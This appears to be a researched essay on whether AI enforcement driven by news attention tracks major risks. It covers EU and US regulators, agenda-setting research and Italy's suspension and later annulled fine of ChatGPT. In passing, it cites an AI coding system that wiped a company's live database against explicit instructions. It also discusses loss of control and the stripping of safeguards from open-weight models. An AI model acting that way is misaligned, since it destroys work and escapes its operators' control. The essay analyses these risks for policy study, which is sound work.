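# Does AI enforcement driven by public attention track the risks that matter most?

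## What is salience-driven enforcement, and what would it mean for it to track risk?

Several kinds of public authority can now act against companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Their powers vary, but include opening investigations, demanding documents, ordering changes, banning products and imposing fines. All of them have far more possible cases than staff to pursue them, and the law usually gives them wide discretion over which to take. Enforcement is salience-driven when public attention determines that choice, so that an authority pursues a company because it is in the news. Some of the best-known actions appear to fit this description, including Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 and several European fines on Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. It is less clear whether attention actually determined the choice of those cases, or whether dangers that seldom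 make the news go unpoliced as a result.

The shortage of staff is well documented. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 70 interviews at privacy regulators in all 27 member states, and a large majority of interviewees called inadequate money and staff a major obstacle to their work. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

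An overloaded authority needs a rule for choosing which cases to handle first, and every rule neglects something. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisor that receives more reports of AI risk than it can handle. Each month it gets on average 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts, whose reports tend to concern rarer and more damaging problems. The supervisor takes reports in order of arrival, at random, by highest risk, or by a mix of high risk and variety. The last two rules did better against high-impact risks, especially those that experts identified, but could neglect systemic problems that ordinary users reported. Users whose reports are ignored may then stop reporting, which further distorts the supervisor's picture of the risks.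 The researchers chose these rates and severities themselves, so the simulation isn't evidence of how real authorities behave. They also didn't test sorting by news coverage, which is the rule this section examines.

### Salience, enforcement and two hidden risks

Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the news and the public at a given time. Researchers often measure it by counting articles; *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news reporting on AI, equates the intensity of coverage with an issue's visibility. Salience can rise or fall sharply while the danger stays the same. Enforcement can also increase salience, because a large fine makes headlines. Only coverage from before an authority acted can therefore help explain why it acted.

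An enforcement action is a formal step by an authority against a named party: an investigation, a demand for information, an order, a ban or a fine. This excludes lawmaking, which public attention may well affect differently. For example, in 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, to prohibit systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, and the same amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. The amendment was lawmaking. An order against a company for breaking the prohibition would be enforcement, and it might not follow soon or at all. The definition also excludes informal talks between officials and companies. This is a real limitation, because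 authorities can achieve a good deal through such talks without leaving a public record.

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or correct. Official definitions vary a good deal. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with the broadest backing. The code of practice under the AI Act refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control". A coding system that wiped a company's live database, against explicit instructions to change nothing, arguably meets the code's definition, but it does not meet the report's because people regained control easily.

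The choice of definition affects when regulators can usefully act. Under the code's wording, they already have incidents to investigate, but under the stricter wording they must act beforehand, since a fine does little good once nobody can stop the system. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

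Capability proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI abilities to more actors, through released or stolen models, copying or wider access. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described a "Proliferation Problem" in which criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can govern gain a model's abilities because its developers published it or thieves stole it. Publishing a model here means releasing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users can remove the safeguards from such "open-weight" models much more easily than from closed ones. The most advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Proliferation also raises the risk of loss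 of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the more actors can develop frontier AI, the harder it becomes for them to agree on a pause.

### Who enforces

**Data protection authorities** are public bodies that enforce privacy law in each EU country; Italy's is the Garante. They mainly enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been in force since 2018 and applies to AI companies whenever they process personal data. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reported that their fines that year totalled €1.15 billion, for breaches of all kinds.

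The GDPR's one-stop shop determines which of these authorities may lead a case. If a company processes data across several countries, the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. That authority investigates, drafts the decision and tries to reach consensus with the other authorities concerned, according to *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board can issue a binding decision if the authorities fail to agree, but they rarely need one. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, 572 of which ended in final decisions, and no binding decisions from the Board.

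Only companies established in the EU can use the one-stop shop, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *One Stop Shop (OSS)*. Privacy World's *EDPB versus Ireland* (2024) explains that the EU establishment must itself decide how the company uses the data and have the power to carry out those decisions. A foreign company with no such establishment can face separate action from every national authority at once. OpenAI was in that position when Italy suspended ChatGPT, as was Clearview AI. If the company later sets up its main establishment in an EU country, pending cases move to that country's authority, according to JD Supra's summary of the European Data Protection Board's opinion.

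**The EU AI Office**, a unit of the European Commission, alone enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model directly, with access to source code if needed, and finally require changes or order the model off the market. Fines run to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to those models. The European Commission lists loss of control among the dangers these makers must address. The Office made its first formal requests for information on 29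 August 2026, according to the trade site Forkast.

In the United States, enforcement falls to older institutions with broader responsibilities. **State attorneys general**, the chief legal officers of the states, can sue companies under state consumer-protection law. California's attorney general can also enforce Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control. The **Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices and can sue companies or compel them to hand over information. The **Commerce Department** controls exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology and can penalise firms that break its rules. This gives it some reach over capability proliferation, but more through hardware and trade than through the conduct of AI developers.

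### What counts as tracking risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced a version of this problem. In 1986 its head asked 75 of the agency's professionals to examine 31 environmental problems. Their 1987 report, as recounted in the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, concluded that the agency's priorities "appear more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The agency's Science Advisory Board returned to the subject in *Reducing Risk* (1990). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited the Board's finding that EPA funding also followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments.

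According to the 1987 report, some problems looked small because the EPA was already working on them, so the agency should not necessarily have moved its people to the biggest risks. *Challenges to environmental engineers* summarises the Board's advice as setting priorities by the potential for risk reduction, which depends on more than the size of a risk.

Enforcement tracks risk to the degree that each further day of work goes where it would prevent the most harm. A ranking by danger alone can miss this. In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a report's priority is log(1 + *a* × *d*), where *a* is how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem and *d* is the damage it could do. The formula leaves out whether the supervisor could do anything about the problem. It also leaves out how much effort the report demands, although the typical expert report in the simulation takes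 about four and a half times as much effort as the typical user report.

Suppose an authority has 100 staff-days to divide between a visible risk, A, and a hidden risk, B. Each of the first 40 days on A averts 1 unit of harm, and each of the first 40 on B averts 2. Every further day on either averts only 0.2, because the most useful work is done. If the authority follows news coverage and gives 80 days to A and 20 to B, it averts 48 units on A (40 plus 40 × 0.2) and 40 on B, 88 in all. An even split would avert 42 units on A and 82 on B, 124 in all. By following the news, the authority averts 36 fewer units of harm than it could have, a loss of more than a quarter.

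Suppose the authority lacks the legal powers to do much about B, so that each of the first 40 days it spends on B averts only 0.3 units. The split by news coverage then averts 54 units, and the even split averts 56.

| Days on A and B | Harm averted, with powers over B | Harm averted, without powers over B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 (by news coverage) | 88 | 54 |
| 50 and 50 | 124 | 56 |
| 0 and 100 | 92 | 24 |

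Misdirected effort does harm only where the authority could have done something about the risk it neglected. In the bottom row, an authority that overcorrects by putting all its effort into the hidden risk does barely better than one that follows the newspapers, and far worse if it has no powers.

Real cases are harder to place in the table. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the routes by which AI abilities spread as "both less visible to regulators and harder to enforce against". Regulators are more likely to neglect risks that are less visible, but less is lost by that neglect if enforcement would have achieved little anyway. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer observe what people do with them. An order to withdraw the model would also leave the downloaded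 copies where they are, so a day of enforcement work before release could be worth many days afterwards.

### Two claims and their rivals

The suspicion about salience-driven enforcement combines two claims. The selection claim is that public attention determines which cases the authority pursues and when, so without the coverage it would have acted later, against someone else, or not at all. The neglect claim is that hidden risks, chiefly loss of control and capability proliferation, therefore get less enforcement than they would if effort were allocated by risk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its new powers, raised the neglect concern just before those powers began, warning Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

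The selection claim could be true without any harm resulting, if the news happened to cover the cases where enforcement does the most good. Hidden risks could also be neglected for reasons unrelated to the news. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, attributed the EPA's difficulty in setting priorities objectively to public and political pressure, but also to detailed statutory instructions, bureaucratic habits and poor data. For AI, four rival explanations for the neglect stand out.

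In data protection, the duty to handle complaints is probably the most serious rival to public attention as an explanation for what gets enforced. The GDPR obliges authorities to deal with every complaint, even petty ones, and some officials FRA interviewed said this left their authority unable to open investigations on its own initiative. Under such a rule, a risk nobody complains about would get less enforcement even without press coverage. In practice the two causes mix, since people may complain because of something they have read.

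The same pattern could arise because some cases are easier to prove than others. FRA's interviewees described trouble assessing electronic evidence and hiring technical experts, and in many member states the companies under investigation have no duty to cooperate. It is easier to build a case or write a news story about a product that anyone can open in a browser than about a safety test inside a laboratory, so coverage and enforcement may coincide without either causing the other.

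Jurisdiction limits which cases an authority can pursue before it decides which ones it should. Several authorities may pursue a company with no EU base because it has no lead authority. In other cases, an authority that has taken no action may be waiting for the lead authority to act.

Finally, an authority can pursue only what its legal mandate allows. Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could talk to the makers of general-purpose models but could not compel or fine them, so we can't infer its priorities from its lack of formal action until then. Since that date, it has had the two options Christoph described in advance. It can routinely send information requests to all the companies that signed the code of practice, or it can wait for a particular failure and react to it.

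## How does public attention reach a regulator's agenda?

Public attention puts a failure on a regulator's agenda only if journalists cover the failure, officials notice the coverage or the public's response to it, and someone moves the case ahead of others in the queue. These steps are part of agenda-setting, the wider process by which the public and officials come to treat some issues, and not others, as important. Political scientists have studied agenda-setting for more than fifty years, but mostly among voters and legislators, who don't open investigations. The last step, from attention to an official's decision on a particular case, therefore needs separate evidence, and some of the most useful comes from studies of drug approval and disaster relief.

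### From the news to the public

The idea of agenda-setting took its modern form in a small study of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters which issues mattered most. Separately, they measured how prominently the newspapers, magazines and television news available to those voters covered each issue. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97. McCombs and Shaw's explanation was that readers judge how much an issue matters by how much coverage editors give it and where they place it.

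The near-perfect correlation is somewhat suspect because it rests on a few broad issues in one town over a few weeks. It also can't show whether the press influenced voters' priorities or followed them. Later comparisons have mostly found correlations of 0.5 or more, which are still substantial. But the theory deals with what people think about, and much less with what they want done. People may rank AI among the top issues yet have no view on whether anyone should investigate a particular company.

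The effect also takes time. *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting* (Stone and McCombs, 1981) used data from Charlotte and Syracuse to estimate that a topic needs two to six months of coverage to become one of the public's leading concerns. When an authority acts within days of a story, its officials are therefore probably responding to the story itself, or to people who saw it, rather than to a shift in public opinion.

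Public interest then fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem at first worries specialists but few others. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines, and the problem is neglected for a long time, with occasional revivals of attention.

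Downs also observed that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than when interest peaks. A regulator that waits for public alarm will therefore tend to start late. However, he noted that the institutions governments create during the alarm usually outlast it. A regulator founded then can keep working after public interest fades, provided it doesn't rely on news coverage to find cases.

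### From attention to new laws

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy to study how issues rose and fell in Washington. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens a "policy window", and advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. If nobody is ready, the window closes with little result. Interviewees treated the media as important in only about a quarter of the interviews, a surprisingly small share and far below that for interest groups.

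In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1993) set out to explain why policy can barely change for decades and then change abruptly. In quiet periods, a small circle of specialists controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image. Critics attack that image and take the issue to another "venue", such as a court, a state government or a rival committee. Each success there attracts more critics and more coverage, so change accelerates. American nuclear power followed this course, as opponents bypassed the officials who had both promoted and regulated it.

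This theory fits enforcement better than Kingdon's because it covers the choice of authority. If an AI company can't use the one-stop shop, its critics could take their concerns to any national privacy regulator in the EU.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the "focusing events" that start such changes. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Insiders therefore lose their usual chance to define the problem before anyone else hears of it. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better policy. Hurricanes had no comparable group and led to less debate about prevention, so a disaster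 was not enough without people organised to press for change. A harm that nobody discovers cannot be a focusing event, which rules out the theft of a model's weights if the developer never notices it.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) gives the most sceptical account. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people voice alarm, others with little information of their own take it as evidence. Still others go along, or keep their doubts private, because they don't want to seem callous. The talk makes the danger easier to recall, which produces more alarm. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this process can set it off deliberately.

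Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical waste dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped bring about Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, even though the evidence of harm to residents' health was disputed. They also thought a cascade could do good by drawing attention to a real danger that officials had neglected. Of the theories so far, theirs deals most directly with mistaken priorities in risk regulation. But it links public attention to regulators mostly through public demand and new legislation, and it doesn't explain how an agency picks one company to investigate.

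### Why an agency would respond

Elected politicians have reason to care about media coverage because voters can reward or punish only the conduct they notice (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024, *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability*). The staff of a privacy authority don't stand for election, so research on agencies has looked for another motive. The best-developed explanation is reputation.

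In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that an agency's influence depends on what doctors, companies, patients and politicians think of it. Those audiences judge it largely by the mistakes they can see, so officials work hardest to avoid visible ones. Carpenter told Harvard Gazette, for *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), that the agency takes a long time over approvals because it "doesn't want to make visible mistakes". In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he described an opposite pressure. Reviewers hurry as the deadline for reviewing a drug approaches, because the main penalty for missing it is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups.

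Concern for reputation can thus make the same agency act faster or more slowly, depending on which failure its critics would notice. An enforcement authority might be criticized for doing nothing about a company that is prominent in the news, or for issuing a hasty order that a court later strikes down.

*Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom, 2013) tested part of this theory on Israel's banking regulator. The regulator tended to respond to public criticism in core areas where its reputation was still weak, and to keep silent where its reputation was strong. The study measured the regulator's public statements, and enforcement may work differently. If enforcement follows the same pattern, a new authority such as the AI Office should be more sensitive to criticism than an old one with an established record.

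### Drug approval and disaster relief

In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter treated each drug review as a decision about when to stop. A longer review lowers the risk of approving a harmful drug, but patients and journalists complain more as the wait goes on. Media coverage of a disease adds to this pressure, so Carpenter predicted that the agency would approve drugs for that disease sooner. The data on approval times fitted the prediction.

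Asthma causes more deaths and hospital stays than arthritis in the United States, yet the FDA took longer to approve drugs for it. The Harvard Gazette reported Carpenter's explanation that arthritis patients tend to be older, richer and more politically active, and that "better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results". Drugs for diseases that keep people in hospital longer were also approved faster, which Carpenter called reassuring, so the FDA was responding to severity as well as attention.

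Drug approval differs from enforcement. Companies submit applications and the agency decides how fast to deal with each one, whereas an enforcement authority must decide whom to pursue. It's also hard to be sure that coverage sped up approvals, since journalists may write more about diseases whose patients most urgently need new drugs. A recent review by Robin Forrest and colleagues found that outside influence on FDA decisions remains difficult to measure, according to RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory specialists.

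It is hard to tell whether news coverage prompts official action, because serious matters attract both journalists and officials, so coverage and action would go together even if officials never looked at the news. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) got around this problem by using whatever else was in the news at the time of a disaster, which changes how much coverage the disaster gets but is unrelated to how much help its victims need.

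Two storms in India show how news coverage can affect government relief. In May 1999, a storm killed a reported 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. A storm of similar size had struck about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

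Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them, and the evening network news covered about 10%. They measured competing news by the dates of the Olympic Games and by "news pressure", the minutes the networks gave to the day's top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster.

Each extra minute of news pressure reduced the chance that a disaster made the news by 1.63 percentage points, and the chance of relief by 1.19 points. If competing stories affect relief only by crowding out coverage, then coverage raised the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points (1.19 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 0.73). A fuller estimate, which adds the Olympics and controls for the number of people killed and affected, is 68 points, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points.

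The weak point is the assumption that competing news affects relief only by changing how much coverage a disaster gets. A huge story might also distract officials directly, whatever the networks show. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore removed the third of each year's observations with the heaviest news pressure. The estimated effect of coverage on relief barely changed, although it became less precise. The effect of the Olympics also remained when they excluded the four summer games that had caused political disputes.

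An effect of about 70 points applies only to disasters that would make the news on a slow day but not on a busy one. The largest disasters get relief regardless of coverage, and many small ones never get it. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably adds no more than 16 points. If regulators behave similarly, a scandal too big to ignore would lead to an investigation even without press coverage, and coverage would mostly affect which middling cases are investigated. That selection effect is weaker than the suspicion about AI enforcement usually implies, but middling cases may be most of what an authority handles.

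The study also shows how attention can lead to neglect. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic disaster to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found that coverage is still uneven. In 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Where officials follow the news, slow disasters without striking pictures therefore get less help.

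Disaster relief is an easier decision than enforcement. For most of the period Eisensee and Strömberg studied, an ambassador who declared a disaster could release up to $25,000 at once, and nobody had much reason to object. An investigation takes months, requires a legal basis and evidence, and usually meets an opponent with good lawyers. These differences should make news coverage a weaker influence on enforcement than on relief. However, Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that media influence may be stronger in foreign policy because people have little direct knowledge of it, and the same could be said of what happens inside an AI laboratory. They also could not tell why officials responded to the news. Citizens may have lobbied for relief, politicians may have wanted good publicity, or officials may have taken a news story as a sign that the public cared.

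### Enforcement makes news too

Enforcement can also lead to press coverage. Mangani and Ramazanova (2023), in *The media coverage of antitrust enforcement*, studied 296 proceedings that Italy's competition authority completed between 1994 and 2019, 203 about cartels and 93 about companies accused of abusing a dominant position. They searched two leading newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *Corriere della Sera*, for articles in the days after each case opened and after it closed.

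At least one of the newspapers reported 52% of case openings and 57% of case closings. They were more likely to report the end of a case if the authority had found a violation. They also favoured cases about services over those about goods, cartel cases involving a foreign firm, and cases about unfair prices or terms. The size of the fine made little difference to the length of the coverage, with an extra million euros associated with fewer than two extra words.

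Mangani and Ramazanova didn't test whether earlier coverage led the authority to open these cases, but their results show how judging enforcement by its famous examples can mislead. Nearly half the cases opened without a report in either newspaper, so a list compiled from the press would omit them and make the authority look more focused on newsworthy targets than it was. Clearview AI and OpenAI are foreign companies that sell services, so newspapers with these habits might well have made their cases prominent however the companies came to the authorities' notice.

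Coverage of enforcement can lead to more enforcement. Competition authorities usually open proceedings after a complaint, and Mangani and Ramazanova argue that good reporting encourages people to come forward. Political scientists use the term "fire-alarm" oversight for this pattern, in which an authority acts on complaints from victims, campaigners or journalists. A widely reported fine may bring in complaints about similar companies, which lead to further cases and further reports. A burst of coverage would then come before many of the later cases, even though the authority itself had started the process.

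Officials also supply some of the news. Mangani and Ramazanova cite a 2017 analysis by Angela Zhang of 1,394 reports on six major Chinese antitrust investigations. It found a bias against the companies under investigation, which it attributed partly to strategic leaks by the regulator. Eisensee and Strömberg cite research by Jonathan Mermin showing that influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television took up the crisis, even though the 1992 US intervention there is one of the standard examples of television driving foreign policy.

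News coverage of regulation seems to follow events in government much of the time. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Trend and Fluctuations in News Attention to Regulation* (2022) tracks more than 600,000 articles in seven US newspapers since 1985. Its index of news attention rose in July 2002, when Congress passed a major law on corporate auditing, and its two largest increases came with the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. These events are mostly lawmaking and politics, but they show that a chart of news and official activity rising together could easily mislead readers into thinking the coverage caused the activity.

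Looking only at coverage from before an authority acted doesn't fully solve the problem. The authority might have leaked the story itself. Or a single event, such as a data breach, might have alerted journalists and officials separately, and the journalists published before the authority acted.

### Attention to AI

For AI, the most detailed statistical evidence here concerns the US Congress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics (including safety, bias and human rights) and competition with other countries, chiefly China. In the main analysis, Schiff estimated how much one group's weekly output rose when another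 group's rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation.

| Who leads whom | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* on Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress on *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Congress on public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |

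*Increase over the weekly average. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In a week with one standard deviation more public messages about AI, members of Congress posted roughly 1.5 more than their average of 6.7. Congress's messages had only a tiny effect on the public's, which suggests that the public was leading. This analysis compares messages within the same week, so Schiff added a second that measures how each group responds to the others in later weeks. In that analysis, public messages accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while the influence of the *New York Times* became uncertain.

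Schiff found clear evidence that the public led Congress on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half. Legislators were evidently hearing about AI's dangers, but Schiff couldn't show that the public was the source. This is a reason to doubt that officials learn about AI risks mainly through public alarm.

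These results have large caveats. People who post under #AI are not typical citizens, and posting on Twitter takes a politician little effort. Schiff warns against reading the main estimates as causal, since outside events could have moved both groups. Schiff also cites a study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019), which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

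The Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines who was driving the public argument about AI. It found 74 opinion pieces focused on AI in leading newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group. The number of pieces rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of articles about short-term risks such as unreliable police software.

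Only 11 of the 74 opinion pieces made a central argument about long-term risk, which the study defined as hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. Politicians wrote none of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four. On Swedish opinion pages, at least, a few academics kept raising the category of risk that includes loss of control. The sample is small, however, and newspaper opinion pages don't show which cases a regulator takes up.

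Neither study measures what an authority did. Eisensee and Strömberg's method could in principle be used to do this. A researcher would compare similar complaints that reached privacy authorities in busy and quiet news periods, and see whether those from quiet periods led to investigations more often. That would take many comparable cases. Eisensee and Strömberg had more than 5,000 disasters, while the AI Office has barely begun to enforce. For the best-known AI cases, a cruder check is to establish what had reached the officials and what the newspapers had printed by the day the authority acted.

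## Why did Italy suspend ChatGPT, and what came of it?

Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened its investigation on its own initiative after press reports of a fault in ChatGPT, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI. Regulators seldom state so plainly that coverage came before action. The statement doesn't show whether the coverage also explains why the Garante went as far as suspending the service, or whether it would have treated a less famous product the same way.

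### The leak and the order

On 20 March 2023, a bug caused ChatGPT to show users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI then confirmed that some users might also have seen ChatGPT Plus subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. On 30 March, the Garante's president used urgent powers to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order effectively suspended the service there.

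The press reports concerned the leak, but the order rested mainly on other grounds. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people, and OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, though it said the service was for those over 13. These problems all predated the leak, and officials could have found most of them by signing up and reading the website once OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Garante ordered nothing for four months, then acted ten days after the leak, which is the best evidence that news coverage affected the timing.

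On 11 April, the Garante agreed to lift the suspension if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT was back in Italy that day, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The table groups the nine conditions by subject.

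| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data in training, and show this to users before they register | Published a privacy policy covering training and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data in training | Added an objection and deletion form for European users, and a way to opt out of training |
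| Let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but said it was still researching correction |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Relied on "legitimate interest", one of the two alternatives the Garante had offered |
| Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm they were old enough |
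| Plan proper age checks by 31 May and introduce them by 30 September | Listed options in May and in September chose an outside firm, Yoti, to check ages by selfie or identity document |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance | Placed adverts in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them, without agreeing the content |

Some of these responses were weak. The first age check accepted whatever date of birth a user typed, and OpenAI offered no reliable way to correct a false statement about someone. In May, the Garante told OpenAI that it strongly objected to the media campaign, which it had not approved, and in June it said the company's revised plans still fell short. OpenAI's failure to run the campaign as ordered later became one of the grounds for the fine.

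### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after the service returned. The Garante sent OpenAI requests for information in April and October 2023 and brought formal charges in January 2024. On 2 November 2024, it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and require it to fund a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It announced the decision on 20 December. According to Newman (2026), in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, this was the first fine on a generative AI developer under EU data protection law. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, trained its models without a legal basis, failed to inform people properly and lacked age checks.

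OpenAI challenged the decision in court on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the campaign, and on 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the whole decision. Her full reasoning became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). She considered only OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

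The dispute concerned the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which the data protection authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority formally recognised its Irish subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante brought its charges. The GDPR has no explicit rule for cases in which a company acquires an establishment partway through.

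The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before 15 February 2024, and it sent Ireland only those it considered ongoing. The judge relied instead on the European Data Protection Board's 2019 opinion on pending cases, which she treated as authoritative even though it isn't binding law. Under that opinion, the first authority keeps a case only if it has already reached a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, because its stated subject was "mainly" breaches of that kind, but the judge rejected this argument because "mainly" does not mean "only".

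She also had a practical objection to the Garante's distinction. It's often unclear whether a breach has ended, so a court would have to examine the breach before it could decide which authority had the right to examine it. The distinction could also divide one company's conduct between several authorities, as had happened here. Other authorities with open cases on the same conduct had already passed their files to Ireland. Because the question was new, the judge left each side to pay its own costs.

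The judgment doesn't undermine the original suspension. OpenAI challenged only the 2024 decision, and the judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings that led to it. By her reasoning, the Garante had the authority to issue a final decision before 15 February 2024, but it decided about eight and a half months too late.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged breaches now. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take them up, since the case file "merely changes hands". Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that an authority takes the lead because a company has an establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no such establishment at the time of its conduct at launch. If they are right, no authority in Europe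 may be able to punish that conduct. They suggest the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

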